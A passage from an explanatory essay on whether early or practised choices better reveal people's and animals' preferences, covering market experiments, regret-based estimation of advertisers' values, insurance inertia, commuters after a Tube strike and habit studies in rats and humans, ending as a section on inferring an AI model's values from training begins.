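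Loomes and colleagues suggest that practice in a market corrects only the mistakes that cost the trader money. Suppose a bet is worth £5 to a student, she bids £3.50 and the price is £3. She gets the bet for less than it is worth to her, so she has no reason to notice that she bid too little. Another student bids £2.50, though the bet is worth only £1 to him. He doesn't get it, so he loses nothing by bidding too much. A mistake costs money only if the price falls between what the bet is worth to someone and what they bid.

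Even if practice removes every costly mistake, a student's final bid shows only whether her true value is above or below the price. Only the trader whose bid sets the price has to bid close to her true value.

### Learning from prices that carry no information

Buying and selling values can also converge without anyone discovering their own preferences. In what Loomes and colleagues call *shaping*, people who aren't sure what something is worth to them take the market price as a hint, even when the price contains no information about how much they will like the item.

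Many earlier experiments used auctions in which the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid. With ten bidders, eight have bid less than the price they then see, so most bids rise if these bidders move towards it. When people are selling, the price is the second-lowest asking price, so most asking prices fall if sellers do the same. The gap between bids and asking prices then closes, just as it would if people were discovering their true values.

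Knetsch, Tang and Thaler separated the two explanations in a 2001 experiment with coffee mugs that Loomes and colleagues describe. In second-price auctions, bids rose and asking prices fell with repetition. But when the ninth-highest bid or ninth-lowest asking price set the price, bids fell and asking prices rose. If practice simply uncovered what a mug was worth to people, the gap between bids and asking prices should have closed under both rules. Loomes and colleagues used the median price in their own experiment so that shaping would not push the typical bid or asking price in either direction. This makes the smaller gap they found better evidence of real correction.

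Experimenters can also remove preference reversals by punishing them. In 1990, Chu and Chu put inconsistent participants through cycles of trades that lost them money each time. The participants soon became consistent and stayed so in new tasks. Later researchers got similar results just by explaining such trades with hypothetical examples. People mainly lowered the price they put on the long shot. They had learned to avoid losing money, which doesn't show that the new price was closer to what the bet was worth to them. Loomes and colleagues add that ordinary shoppers seldom meet anyone who exploits their inconsistencies so directly.

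Sugden has helped run several tests of Plott's hypothesis. In a 2001 paper with Robin Cubitt and Chris Starmer, and in later work, he and his colleagues found that people often continued to violate expected utility theory, the standard account of consistent choice under risk, after repeated experience with real money at stake. Other results are more favourable to Plott's hypothesis. Delaney and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who saw the outcomes of their gambles violated the theory less as they went on, while people who repeated the task without seeing outcomes did not improve.

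Braga and Starmer consider what such inconsistencies mean for the surveys governments use to value things without a market price, such as a clean river. On one interpretation they examine, the standard theory of preference still holds and the inconsistencies are errors in what people say they prefer. Survey designers would then have good reason to let people practise before answering, but someone who had never thought about what the river was worth might pick up a value during the practice.

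In a 1996 comment, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman made a more basic objection to Plott's approach, which uses rational choice to explain practised behaviour and psychology to explain only the deviations from it. His example, which Sugden quotes, is that people judge distance partly by how blurred things look, so they overestimate distances in fog. Someone who studied only accurate judgements might never find out that blur was a cue. This is a reason for observers to keep the record of a person's early mistakes, which can show how that person turns preferences into choices.

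### When the first choice creates the preference

Plott and Kahneman disagree about how to explain early mistakes, but people may not have had a preference to be mistaken about. Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec named this possibility *coherent arbitrariness* in 2003. Loomes and colleagues report that the three found that an arbitrary number, or *anchor*, influenced how much people said a good was worth, and that the influence persisted in repeated markets.

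Suppose that two women with the same tastes come across an unfamiliar cheese. One happens to see it first at £12 and decides it is worth about £10 to her. The other sees it first at £6 and settles on £5. From then on, each consistently buys the cheese when it costs less than her figure, leaves it when it costs more, and will pay more for a larger piece. Their purchases would pass the tests of revealed preference described in the last section, because those tests compare a person's choices only with one another. An observer could predict each woman's next purchase, but he would be wrong to conclude that she had valued the cheese at her figure before she saw the price.

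To test whether practice uncovers an existing preference, a researcher would have to compare people who started from different anchors. Their values should converge with practice if the preference already existed, and stay apart if the anchor created it. Ariely and colleagues found that the differences persisted, which counts against Plott's view that practice uncovers existing preferences, at least for goods that people have little idea how to value.

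This is also a problem for the claim about learning, which assumes that the agent has a fixed reward function and gradually discovers it. If the first price she sees partly creates her preference, a record of her early choices shows how the preference formed, and there is no earlier preference for the observer to recover. That record may still help him, because it shows which price came first. An observer who started watching later couldn't know that a different first price would have led to a different preference.

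Some inconsistent choices are easier to resolve. In an email to Sugden in 2015, Kahneman described an informal study of two questions about a theatregoer who must decide whether to buy a ticket. In one, she has lost the ticket she already had, and in the other, she has lost cash worth the same amount. People who answered the lost-ticket question first often said they would not buy, then said they would when asked about the lost cash. People who answered the lost-cash question first said they would buy and kept to that answer. Kahneman concluded that people regarded their answer about the cash as closer to what they really wanted.

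People could not resolve some other inconsistencies. When Kahneman and Amos Tversky showed people that their choice between two public health programmes depended on whether the question mentioned lives saved or lives lost, they did not know which choice they preferred. Kahneman took this to mean that they had no underlying preference. Sugden doubts that people have stable views about which of their choices are the true ones, even in the easier cases. Still, the ticket example suggests a modest test, in which an observer shows someone her inconsistent choices and sees which she keeps.

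### Settling down before trying everything

Even a person with a definite preference may stop exploring before she discovers it. Delaney and colleagues tested this in an online experiment with 646 people. They controlled how much each good was worth to each participant, which isn't possible with real food.

Participants spent a small budget in each of 10 or 20 rounds on bread and ten imaginary fruits. Each unit of bread earned 65 points, and each fruit had a fixed value between 50 and 80 points that differed from person to person. At first, participants saw only a guess of each fruit's value, which could be wrong by up to 25 points for some participants and 49 for others. They saw the true value once they had bought a unit of the fruit. Each fruit was on sale in only a quarter or half of the rounds. Participants exchanged their points for money at the end.

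People's choices matched their preferences better after practice. Among participants with 20 rounds, the share who made the best choice given their beliefs at the time rose from 42 per cent in the first round to 69 per cent in the last. By then, participants were earning 95 per cent of what they could have earned with full knowledge. Their choices also became much more stable, and in the last three rounds 86 per cent bought nothing they hadn't tried before.

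But participants whose choices were stable had not necessarily discovered everything they would like. Only half had tried every fruit by the end. About a third had tried every fruit that seemed better than bread, but had missed at least one that actually was. For example, someone who guessed that a fruit was worth 60 might never buy it, although it was really worth 78. Underestimates like this tended to last, whereas anyone who overrated a fruit was likely to buy it and find out. By round 20, participants underrated the fruits they had not tried by 15 points on average.

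A participant's late choices matched her preferences better than her early ones did, but an observer needed to see the early choices to know which late ones to trust as evidence of her preferences. Someone who saw only the last few rounds would probably conclude that she disliked every fruit she didn't buy. Someone who had watched from the start could distinguish the fruits she had bought once and dropped, which she knew were worse than what she was buying, from the fruits she had never bought, which she only guessed were worse.

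After one purchase, the software told participants exactly how much they would like a fruit. A real first taste is less reliable, so the experiment makes discovering a preference easier than it normally is. Participants also had little reason to try anything new in the final rounds, which may explain some of the stability. In 21 per cent of all choices, they bought something they had tried even though they knew another available good was worth more to them. Most of these mistakes were small, and they became less common over time.

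### Inferring an advertiser's value from low regret

Search companies have a practical reason to infer preferences from people who are still learning. They auction advertising slots, and each advertiser bids an amount per click. The companies want to know how much a click is worth to each advertiser so that they can predict how she would respond to a change in the auction rules. Economists had usually assumed that the bidders had reached an *equilibrium*, in which no bidder could do better by changing only her own bid.

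Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015), in *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, replaced this with the weaker assumption that the advertiser's regret is small, meaning that she earned nearly as much as she would have with the best single bid throughout. She may still be experimenting, and the observer doesn't need to know how she chooses her bids.

He does need to know what would have happened if she had bid differently, which the search engine can calculate because it has everyone's bids. For any fixed bid $b'$, let $\Delta P(b')$ be how many more clicks per auction that bid would have brought her, and $\Delta C(b')$ how much more she would have paid. If a click is worth $v$ to her and her average regret is at most $\varepsilon$, then for every $b'$,

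$$v\,\Delta P(b') \le \Delta C(b') + \varepsilon.$$

No other bid would have gained her more than $\varepsilon$. Bids that would have brought more clicks give an upper limit on $v$, and bids that would have brought fewer give a lower limit.

Suppose a higher bid would have brought an advertiser 20 more clicks a day for another £40. If she has no regret, a click must be worth at most £2 to her, or she would have gained by bidding higher. Suppose a lower bid would have lost her 30 clicks and saved £30. Then a click must be worth at least £1. If her regret could be as much as £6 a day, the range widens to between £0.80 and £2.30. Comparing her bid with other possible bids may narrow the range again.

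An observer who sees only a no-regret learner's choices can be sure of learning which option is best, but nothing more. A search engine that watches an advertiser bid can learn more because it also knows what each bid would have cost. The advertiser weighs clicks against money, so the search engine can measure in money how much the advertiser values a click.

*Response Prediction for Low-Regret Agents* (Alaei, Badanidiyuru and colleagues, 2019) applies the same idea to any choice between options with changing, publicly known costs. An observer keeps track of all the values that would make the agent's regret acceptably low, and predicts that the agent will choose whichever option is best under the largest share of them. The paper proves that the observer's total regret from acting on these predictions would be at most proportional to $k^4(f(T)+1)\log T$, where $k$ is the number of options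 and $f(T)$ is the limit on the agent's regret after $T$ rounds. For three options, a limit of 12 and 10,000 rounds, this expression is about 9,700, or nearly 1 per round, while values lie between 0 and 1. The guarantee therefore means little until there are many more rounds.

Nekipelov and colleagues applied their method to a week of data from nine advertising accounts on Bing. They chose accounts whose bids changed often, probably because software set them. For each advertisement, they estimated the advertiser's value per click as the one that made regret smallest as a share of what the best fixed bid would have earned. In a typical account, the average bid was about 60 per cent of this value.

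Regret was almost zero for about 30 per cent of the advertisements. For the rest, it was spread fairly evenly between 0 and 40 per cent, which Nekipelov and colleagues take as a sign that the advertisers were still learning how to bid on them. The researchers could not check this, because nobody outside the firms knew what a click was worth. The low regret isn't independent evidence of good bidding either, because the researchers chose the click values that made regret as low as possible.

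### Checking the estimates against known values

In an experiment, researchers can know people's values because they assign them. *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics* (Nisan and Noti, 2018) uses data from 120 people who bid against each other in groups of five. The experimenters randomly assigned each group member a value of 21, 27, 33, 39 or 45 coins, which the software credited to them for every click. An auction took place every second for 25 minutes, and participants could change their bids at any time. Half of them knew their own value from the start, and the rest had to work it out from their earnings.

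Half the groups played under the *generalised second-price* rule that search engines commonly use, in which each winner pays the lowest bid that would have kept her slot. The other half played under the *VCG* rule, in which each bidder does best by bidding what a click is worth to her.

The participants never settled, and changed their bids increasingly often as the session went on, even under VCG when they knew their own values. But their regret, measured minute by minute, fell in every version of the experiment, to around 15 per cent of the best possible earnings. Late bids therefore matched the assigned values better than early ones did, as Plott would expect.

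The improvement was uneven. In the second half, participants with the highest value lost less than 6 per cent of what the best fixed bid would have earned them, while those with the lowest lost more than 50 per cent. The low-value participants bid too much when they should have accepted the slots that attracted few clicks. Nisan and Noti suggest that they found this frustrating and kept trying to win. Since the values were assigned at random, a difference in ability can't explain the result. The result also means that an observer can't assume, as Nekipelov and colleagues did, that someone with high regret is probably a beginner.

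Nisan and Noti estimated each participant's value from the second half alone. Under VCG, the low-regret method and the equilibrium method, which takes a participant's average bid, both had an overall error of 23.4 per cent. Under the second-price rule, the low-regret method had an error of 25.5 per cent, against 28.9 and 30.6 per cent for two equilibrium methods. All the methods did worst with the low-value participants. Under VCG, the low-regret method's error was around 40 per cent for those with the lowest value and 13 per cent for those with the highest.

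These errors are large. Someone who guessed 33 coins for every participant, without looking at any bids, would have had an error of 31 per cent by the same measure. One of the equilibrium methods did no better. The low-regret method did somewhat better with weaker assumptions. But even after more than 12 minutes of practice, the participants' bids were a poor guide to their values.

### Allowing for people who regret some of what they do

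The low-regret method picks the single value that makes a person's choices look most successful. In *A "Quantal Regret" Method for Structural Econometrics in Repeated Games*, Nisan and Noti (2017) improved on this method by considering how quickly her regret would rise if the value were higher or lower.

In one example, a player repeatedly chooses Up or Down while an opponent chooses Left or Right. Down earns the player 9 against Left and 10 against Right. Up earns $x$ against Left and nothing against Right, and the observer wants to find $x$. In one session, opponents played Left 68 per cent of the time, so Down earned 9.32 on average and Up earned $0.68x$. Players chose Up 11 per cent of the time. An equilibrium analyst would infer from this that the two options earned the same on average, which makes $x$ about 13.7.

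But people who choose Up so rarely may just be making an occasional mistake. They would be losing only 0.33 per round by not always playing Down if $x$ were 10, but about 2.1 per round by not always playing Up if $x$ were 17. So 10 is more plausible than 17, although both are about equally far from 13.7. Nisan and Noti therefore average all the possible values of $x$, weighting each by $\exp(-\lambda\times\text{regret})$. The constant $\lambda$ sets how unlikely large regret is, much as beta does for a Boltzmann policy. With $\lambda = 3$, the estimate is 10.2, and the true value was 10.

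They compared the methods on 108 sessions of such games and on the auctions. The table gives the typical error (the square root of the average squared error), in points for the games and coins for the auctions.

| Method | Two-player games | VCG auctions | Second-price auctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 3.41 | 6.46 | 9.73 or 9.87 |
| Lowest regret | 3.25 | 6.26 | 8.02 |
| Quantal regret | 2.29 | 4.22 | 5.09 |
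| Guessing 33 for everyone | – | 8.49 | 8.49 |

The quantal method was clearly the best across a wide range of $\lambda$. Some of its advantage in the auctions may come from averaging, which pulls extreme estimates towards the middle of the range the observer considers. This helps if the true values lie near the middle. But in the two-player games, changing the observer's range made little difference.

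The quantal method's advantage held in the auctions whether or not Nisan and Noti discarded the early bids. They did not compare estimates from the first half of a session alone with estimates from the second half alone. Their data would allow this comparison, which would be the most direct test on real people of the claim about learning. A method that uses only the regret each value implies would probably do worse on the early bids, since regret was higher then. The observer would need a model of how people change their bids to learn more from the early ones.

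### Predicting bids when conditions change

In *Bid Prediction in Repeated Auctions with Learning*, Noti and Syrgkanis (2020) built such models and tested them on two weeks of Bing data from several thousand advertisers. They estimated each advertiser's value with the quantal method, then used part of her record to estimate how strongly she reacted to her results. In one model, she is a gradient learner, who moves her bid each hour in the direction that would have raised her profit the hour before.

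For bids at the end of the same period, the gradient model had an average prediction error of 12 per cent, compared with 27 per cent for a model in which the advertiser always switches to the best bid for the previous hour. Machine-learning methods that extrapolated only from past bids did slightly better, with errors as low as 10 per cent. But the gradient model did better than those methods when conditions changed. Noti and Syrgkanis chose days when an advertiser bid much more in the daytime than at night, fitted the models to the night-time bids and predicted the daytime ones. The gradient model's error was 16.5 per cent, compared with 19.1 per cent for the best method that used only past bids.

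An estimate of what the advertiser wanted was therefore most useful when her circumstances changed. The result is weaker evidence that she was learning, because a model in which she switches to the best recent bid but is reluctant to move far from her last one predicted about as well as the gradient model in the first test. Many advertisers may simply dislike changing their bids much.

The predictions improved further when Noti and Syrgkanis allowed for the possibility that advertisers cared about how prominently their advertisements appeared, as well as about clicks and money. The median error in the first test fell from 9.3 to 7.8 per cent. Wanting prominence may be sensible for a real firm, since people can notice an advertisement without clicking on it. In Nisan and Noti's experiment, a prominent slot earned participants nothing except through clicks, so the researchers treated the low-value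 participants' high bids as irrational. But those participants may have enjoyed winning and been willing to pay for it. If so, some of the error in the estimates came from the researchers' assumption that participants wanted only coins.

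## Do established habits still follow what people and animals want?

Practice removes some of a beginner's mistakes, but a choice that suited someone when she settled on it may not suit her years later. Suppose A's cook leaves, and the office worker's lunches there fall to an average of 0.4, below the 0.5 she would get at B. She stays at A because finding out when B is busy and learning a new way back seem more trouble than they're worth. A newcomer with the same tastes but no usual café goes to B. A colleague who sees only the office worker's steady visits to A will conclude that she likes it better.

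### Employees who kept their old insurance

It is hard to measure how much the trouble of switching matters, because someone who keeps buying the same thing may simply like it. The economist Benjamin Handel found a large American employer whose records let him separate the two explanations. One year the firm changed its menu of health plans and made every employee choose again. In the following years, employees who did nothing stayed in the same plan, although the premiums changed considerably. Three of the plans gave access to the same doctors and covered the same treatments, so employees had only financial reasons to prefer one to another.

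Handel used medical records to predict each family's bills under each plan. He inferred how much employees feared large bills from the plans they picked in the year everyone had to choose, then used the later years to measure how far they departed from what people with those tastes would have chosen.

Handel's *Nudging people with better information may actually hurt health insurance markets* (LSE, 2014) compares two groups of employees at a firm where the premium for the most comprehensive plan rose sharply one year. People who joined the firm that year were much less likely to choose the plan than people who had joined a year earlier, many of whom already had it and would keep it if they did nothing. The groups had about 1,500 members each and almost identical demographics.

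Handel estimated the average cost of inertia at $2,032 a year. In the model, this is closer to the most employees would forgo before switching, although the summary describes it as what they do forgo. The estimate was about $1,700 for single employees and $2,500 for those with dependants, before adjustments for other characteristics. Those with dependants had roughly three times as much money at stake, so the difference should have been larger if inattention alone explained the inertia.

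Many of these employees didn't respond when the premiums changed, as a settled agent that never makes mistakes would have. An observer who saw only their later choices could have mistaken their inertia for a strong preference for comprehensive insurance.

The employees' first choices were therefore more informative than their later ones because the employees had to make a decision. They weren't exploring, since they chose only once, from a list. Their choices would have been just as informative if the firm had made them choose again after ten years. The comparison supports watching people when they have to decide, which newcomers do more often than others.

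### Inertia that looks like fear

*Health Insurance for "Humans"* (Handel and Kolstad, 2013) measured how much inertia can distort an inferred preference. It studied a firm with more than 50,000 employees that offered two health plans with the same doctors and treatments. One plan was comprehensive, while the other had a lower premium but left employees to pay more of their own bills. Many employees chose the comprehensive plan even though the other would probably have saved them a substantial amount with little extra risk.

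If fear of large bills were the only explanation, the employees would have to be very fearful. Handel and Kolstad expressed this level of fear as the most a person would risk losing on a coin toss that could win them $1,000.

| What the model allows for | Largest acceptable loss |
|---|---|
| Fear of risk only | $367 |
| Fear of risk and inertia | $812 |
| Also poor information and expected hassle | $913 |

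Most of the apparent fear disappeared once inertia, estimated by comparing new employees with existing ones, was taken into account. The remaining change came from accounting for what employees knew, which was measured by a survey. About 20 per cent wrongly believed that the comprehensive plan gave access to more doctors and treatments, and another 30 per cent weren't sure. New employees can be misinformed too, so even a choice made without inertia doesn't reliably show what someone prefers.

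The firm later withdrew the comprehensive plan. Under the first model, the extra risk would have been as bad for the average employee as losing $511, compared with $148 under the model with inertia and $62 under the full model. An employer who relied on the first figure might have kept a plan that its staff valued much less than their choices suggested.

### When staying put is a preference

Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and attribute to inertia what is really a lasting taste. Someone may stay with an insurer for years because it covers a hospital she trusts, which the researcher can't see. Pakes, Porter and colleagues (2021), in *Unobserved Heterogeneity, State Dependence, and Health Plan Choices*, model the value of plan $d$ to a person in year $t$ as

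$$U_{d,t} = -\gamma\,(p_{d,t} + \kappa\,z_{d,t}) + \lambda_d + \varepsilon_{d,t}.$$

$p_{d,t}$ is the price, $\gamma$ is how much the person minds paying, and $z_{d,t}$ is 1 if choosing the plan means switching and 0 otherwise. $\kappa$ is the switching cost, $\lambda_d$ is the person's lasting taste for the plan, and $\varepsilon_{d,t}$ covers temporary influences on the choice. A researcher who leaves out $\lambda_d$ will attribute its effect to $\kappa$, because people tend to be in plans they already like.

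To separate lasting tastes from the switching cost $\kappa$, Pakes and colleagues track the same people as prices rise and fall. Suppose 100 people have been in a plan for two years at $60 a month. The price rises to $80 and 30 of them leave. It then falls to $55 and 20 come back. The plan is now cheaper than it was at the start, but only 90 of the 100 are in it. Their lasting tastes have not changed, so Pakes and colleagues attribute the other ten staying away to the cost of switching back. This puts a lower limit on $\kappa$. There is also an upper limit, because the 20 would not have returned if $\kappa$ were very high.

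This method put the cost of switching in a subsidised Massachusetts insurance programme at $102 to $186 a year, or as much as $450 allowing for sampling error. Standard methods gave $989 to $1,527 for the same programme. When Pakes and colleagues made stronger assumptions about the temporary influences, their estimate was $591. The result therefore depends a good deal on the model, but even this estimate was well below the standard ones.

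This doesn't refute Handel's estimate, because the plans Handel compared had the same doctors, unlike the Massachusetts plans. But it makes high estimates from other markets harder to interpret. For example, *Inertia, Market Power, and Adverse Selection in Health Insurance* puts inertia on California's insurance exchange at 44 per cent of the average premium. If part of that is loyalty to a doctor, the figure overstates how far people's settled choices there depart from their preferences.

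Supermarket shoppers show a similar persistence, and are more likely to buy a brand if they bought it last time. Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi (2010), in *State dependence and alternative explanations for consumer inertia*, found that this remained after they allowed very flexibly for differences in taste between households, and that temporary shifts in taste didn't explain it either. They then compared three possible causes: shoppers might avoid the effort of searching for alternatives, still be learning about the brands, or come to like a brand more because they bought it. The data fitted the last, which they call loyalty, but not search or learning.

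If a shopper regularly buys one brand out of loyalty, she does prefer it. But her preference may depend on what was on offer on her first visit, as with the two women who first saw the same cheese at different prices. An observer would need to see her early purchases to find out.

Most purchase records start too late to show how habits formed, because the first purchase in a household's file already depends on earlier ones that nobody recorded. *State-Dependent Demand Estimation with Initial Conditions Correction* (Simonov, Dubé and colleagues, 2020) showed that common ways of dealing with this gap give biased results even when the record is long. The estimated effect of past purchases can be wrong by a factor of 2 to 2.5. Simonov and colleagues instead estimate the missing purchase along with everything else, assuming that prices and purchases had already reached a stable pattern. In simulations,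 this method recovered the true effect from fairly short records. So for a mature product, a good model can partly make up for the missing early data.

### Giving up on the better option

Someone can also settle on the wrong option because she stopped exploring, even if she explored as well as anyone could. Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, considered a shop owner who doesn't know how likely customers are to buy at each of two prices. She learns a little from each sale or refusal about the price she charged, and nothing about the other. Rothschild proved that even an owner who experiments optimally, given that she values early profits more than later ones, may settle permanently on the less profitable price.

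Suppose the office worker can always get a lunch worth 0.55 at A. Each lunch at a new café, D, is worth 1 if she enjoys it and 0 if she doesn't, and she considers every proportion of enjoyable lunches equally likely. Her discount factor is 0.9 per lunch, so eating at A for ever is worth 0.55/(1 − 0.9), or 5.5.

Trying D once is worthwhile, because she can keep going there if it's good. But if the first lunch is bad, she expects to enjoy only a third of the lunches there. Even allowing for what she might learn, going back to D is worth only about 5.4, so she returns to A. She learns nothing more about D while she eats at A, so she makes the same choice every day after that. Even if she would have enjoyed 80 per cent of the lunches at D, there was a 20 per cent chance that the first would put her off for good.

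Discounting makes it sensible to stop. With a discount factor of 0.99, she would try D at least once more, and the upper-confidence-bound learner described earlier never entirely stops trying any option.

A colleague who arrives later sees her eat at A every day and concludes that A is better for her than D. A colleague who saw her try D doesn't know which is better for her, but he knows she rejected D after a single lunch. He therefore has little reason to treat her later choices as evidence that A is better. In Delaney and colleagues' experiment with imaginary fruits, early choices also showed which later choices were based on experience.

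### Commuters who lost their usual route

In *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation*, the economists Larcom, Rauch and Willems (2017) used a strike on the London Underground to test whether real people settle too soon. They examined electronic travel card records covering four weeks in early 2014. The strike, on 5 and 6 February, closed 171 of the 270 stations for at least part of the time. Service was back to normal by the morning of 7 February. If commuters had already found their best routes, they should all have gone back to them.

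The 2015 working paper followed 18,113 people who travelled in the morning rush hour on every normal weekday in the period and on at least one strike day. Larcom and colleagues compared how people behaved after the strike, depending on whether they had had to change their journeys during it. Among commuters who had made exactly the same journey every working day before the strike, those who deviated during it were 5.4 percentage points more likely to make a different journey on 14 February than those who hadn't. *The upside of London Tube strikes* (2015) describes this as about one in 20 sticking with a new route.

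That figure may be somewhat too high, because someone who moved house or changed jobs in early February would also have deviated during the strike and carried on doing so. Larcom and colleagues also compared people whose usual station had closed with those whose station had stayed open, and found a difference of 2.6 points. This second figure may be too low, because the comparison counts people as undisturbed if the strike closed only a station where they changed trains. The true figure probably lies between the two, although Larcom and colleagues think it is closer to 5.4.

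The effect was stronger where the Underground map distorts distances more. The map doesn't show, for example, that Covent Garden and Leicester Square stations are only 260 metres apart. There was also some evidence that commuters on slower lines were more likely to switch. Both patterns suggest that people had stayed on worse routes because they didn't know about better ones.

Larcom and colleagues calculated that the disrupted commuters saved an average of 40 seconds a day, worth about £380 over four years. A commuter who weighed the costs and benefits correctly would therefore have refused to try a new route only if a single day's trial cost her more than £380. They consider such a high cost implausible and conclude that people experiment too little.

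The £380 is scaled down from an estimate of the value of saving 44 minutes a day. It implies that an hour less on the train is worth around £35, more than twice the average Londoner's hourly take-home pay at the time. If time were valued at take-home pay instead, the figure would be about £140, still a lot for one morning's experiment. The calculation also leaves out other advantages of a new route, such as a less crowded train. So although a careful person can settle on the wrong option, as Rothschild showed, these commuters seem to have been less careful than that.

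About 95 per cent of the commuters disrupted by the strike went back to their old routes. This doesn't show that those routes were best, because the strike was a bad time to try an alternative, with fewer trains and bigger crowds.

The study shows that a disruption is informative and can start a new period of learning. One commuter had always travelled from Sydenham to Canary Wharf. During the strike, this person tried starting from Elverson Road, then alternated between the two routes for a while before settling on the new one. An observer who saw those alternating days could tell that the commuter was comparing the routes, which the steady journeys before and after would not have shown. The study has no record of how anyone behaved when they were new to London, so it can't show whether their early journeys would have revealed more than their later ones.

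### Does the rat still want the food?

The office worker who stays at A to save trouble still cares what her lunch is like. If it became bad enough, she would leave, whereas someone acting purely from habit would not. Psychologists test for habits with *outcome devaluation*, which they developed for rats:

1. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for food pellets.
2. Away from the lever, the experimenter makes the pellets unattractive. One way is to let the rat eat some and then inject it with lithium chloride, which makes it feel ill. Rats in a comparison group also become ill, but not after eating the pellets.
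3. The experimenter puts the rat back with the lever and counts how often it presses. The lever no longer delivers anything.
4. Afterwards, the experimenter offers the rat some pellets to check that it really does reject them.

The third step has to take place without food. If pressing still produced pellets, the rat could learn by trial and error that it no longer liked them, and even a habit would fade. Without pellets, the rat can press less only by combining two things it already knows: that the lever produces pellets and that pellets are now unpleasant.

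Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson showed in *Instrumental Responding Following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981) that what rats do for food can depend on whether they still want it. Their rats earned one kind of pellet by pressing a lever and got another kind free. Rats that had become averse to the earned kind pressed less than those that had become averse to the free kind. In *Variations in the Sensitivity of Instrumental Responding to Reinforcer Devaluation* (1982), Adams varied the amount of training. Rats trained for 100 rewarded presses pressed less once the pellets had lost their value, but rats trained for 500 pressed about as much as the comparison group, even though they would now refuse the pellets.

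This is the clearest case of early behaviour following preferences better than late behaviour. Someone who watched only the heavily trained rats would wrongly infer that they wanted the pellets. But watching the rats learn would not have shown which group would stop pressing once the pellets lost their value, because both groups still wanted the food at that stage. The experimenter had to devalue the pellets to reveal the difference.

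More training doesn't always produce a habit, even in rats. In *Choice and Contingency in the Development of Behavioral Autonomy During Instrumental Conditioning* (2010), Kosaki and Dickinson gave some rats two actions that produced different foods. After extended training, these rats still performed an action less when its food was devalued, while rats with only one action did not. Observers trying to infer preferences usually watch an agent choose between options, and the rats' behaviour still followed what they wanted in that situation.

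### Habits as a record of repetition

What does an overtrained rat's pressing tell an observer? On one widely used account, a habit stores the value that an action had in the past, much as a Q-learner does. The pressing would then be an out-of-date record of a real preference. Kevin Miller, Amitai Shenhav and Elliot Ludvig proposed in *Habits Without Values* (2019) that it may not record a preference at all. In their model, the strength of a habit, $H(a)$, changes after every choice by the rule

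$$H_{t+1}(a) = H_t(a) + \alpha\,\big(c_t(a) - H_t(a)\big),$$

where $c_t(a)$ is 1 if the agent has just taken action $a$ and 0 if it took another, and $\alpha$ sets how fast habits form. The reward doesn't appear anywhere in the rule. Whatever the agent does often becomes a habit, including things it did for reasons that no longer apply.

A second part of the model selects actions by their expected results, and a third sets the weight of each of the other two. Habit gets more weight when it is strong, and less when the agent's actions strongly affect what it receives. Early in training, the rat's habits are weak, so its behaviour depends mostly on what it wants. Habit takes over once the rat has repeated the action enough times.

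Suppose the office worker has settled on A when her employer gives her vouchers for 60 free lunches at B, and she uses them all. If $\alpha$ is 0.05, the strength of her habit of going to B is at least $1 - 0.95^{60}$, or about 0.95, and her habit of going to A has almost gone. When the vouchers run out, she may keep eating at B, although she has liked A better all along. If habits stored values, each lunch she paid for at B would lower its stored value until she went back to A. Under Miller and colleagues' rule, each lunch at B strengthens the habit, however disappointing it is, and only the part of her that considers results can bring her back to A.

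A colleague who arrived after the vouchers had run out would get her preference backwards, while one who had seen them handed out would know why she started going to B. So if this theory is right, early behaviour matters because it shows what first caused the repetition, which has little to do with exploration.

Miller and colleagues showed in simulations that their model reproduces the main findings on overtraining in animals. It also fits the tendency of people and animals to repeat their recent choices whether or not those choices were rewarded. But they built the model to explain existing findings, and a theory based on stored values can explain many of the same ones.

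### Longer training in people

Elizabeth Tricomi, Bernard Balleine and John O'Doherty reported in *A Specific Role for Posterior Dorsolateral Striatum in Human Habit Learning* (2009) that a few days' practice at a simple task can make people, like rats, ignore a change in the value of its result. Hungry volunteers pressed buttons to earn two kinds of snack, then ate one kind until they no longer wanted it. Those who had trained for one day then pressed less for that snack, but those who had trained for three days did not.

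In *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (2018), Sanne de Wit and colleagues described five failed attempts to get the same result. They used several kinds of task, including some in which people worked to avoid something unpleasant, and tried twice to repeat the 2009 experiment. Longer training did not make people less sensitive to a change in value in any of the five attempts.

Four laboratories then carried out a joint study, following a plan they had published in advance. *Determining the Effects of Training Duration on the Behavioral Expression of Habitual Control in Humans* (2022), by Eva Pool and colleagues, reports that longer training again had no overall effect. In a further analysis, people with low stress seemed to become more habitual with training, while people with high stress seemed habitual from the start. This analysis was not planned, so its result is more a suggestion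 for another experiment than a finding.

These failures considerably weaken the argument from rats to people. An observer can't assume that a person who has done something many times has stopped caring about the result. People may still have such habits, though. Three days of pressing buttons is very little practice compared with years of going to the same café, and someone who knows she is in an experiment may pay more attention to what she is doing than she would at lunch.

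Some evidence suggests that habits formed outside the laboratory can persist even when people dislike the result. In *The Pull of the Past* (2011), David Neal, Wendy Wood and colleagues gave cinema-goers either fresh or week-old popcorn. People who rarely ate popcorn at the cinema ate less if it was stale. Those who usually ate it there ate about as much either way, although they didn't like the stale popcorn. In a meeting room, away from the familiar surroundings, regular popcorn eaters also ate less if it was stale. But people already had their habits before the study, so the regular eaters may have differed from the others in other ways.

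A practised habit can also stay hidden when people have time to choose, but take over when they must respond quickly. Robert Hardwick and colleagues, in *Time-Dependent Competition Between Goal-Directed and Habitual Response Preparation* (2019), had people learn which key to press for each of several symbols, and then changed some of the pairings. When people had enough time, they pressed the new key. When they had to respond within a fraction of a second, those who had practised the original pairings for four days often pressed the old one.

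## Can an AI system's values be read from how it changes during training?

The office worker ate the lunches, noticed which ones she enjoyed and decided where to go next. When developers train an AI model by reinforcement learning, they split these jobs up. The model produces answers to a task, and a *grader* (usually another program) scores them. A training algorithm then does the learning by adjusting the model's *parameters*, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

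Someone watching these changes could be trying to find out either which reward the algorithm is using or what the trained model pursues. Developers usually know the reward because they chose the grader, but they are much less sure what the model pursues.

### Is the reward what the model wants?

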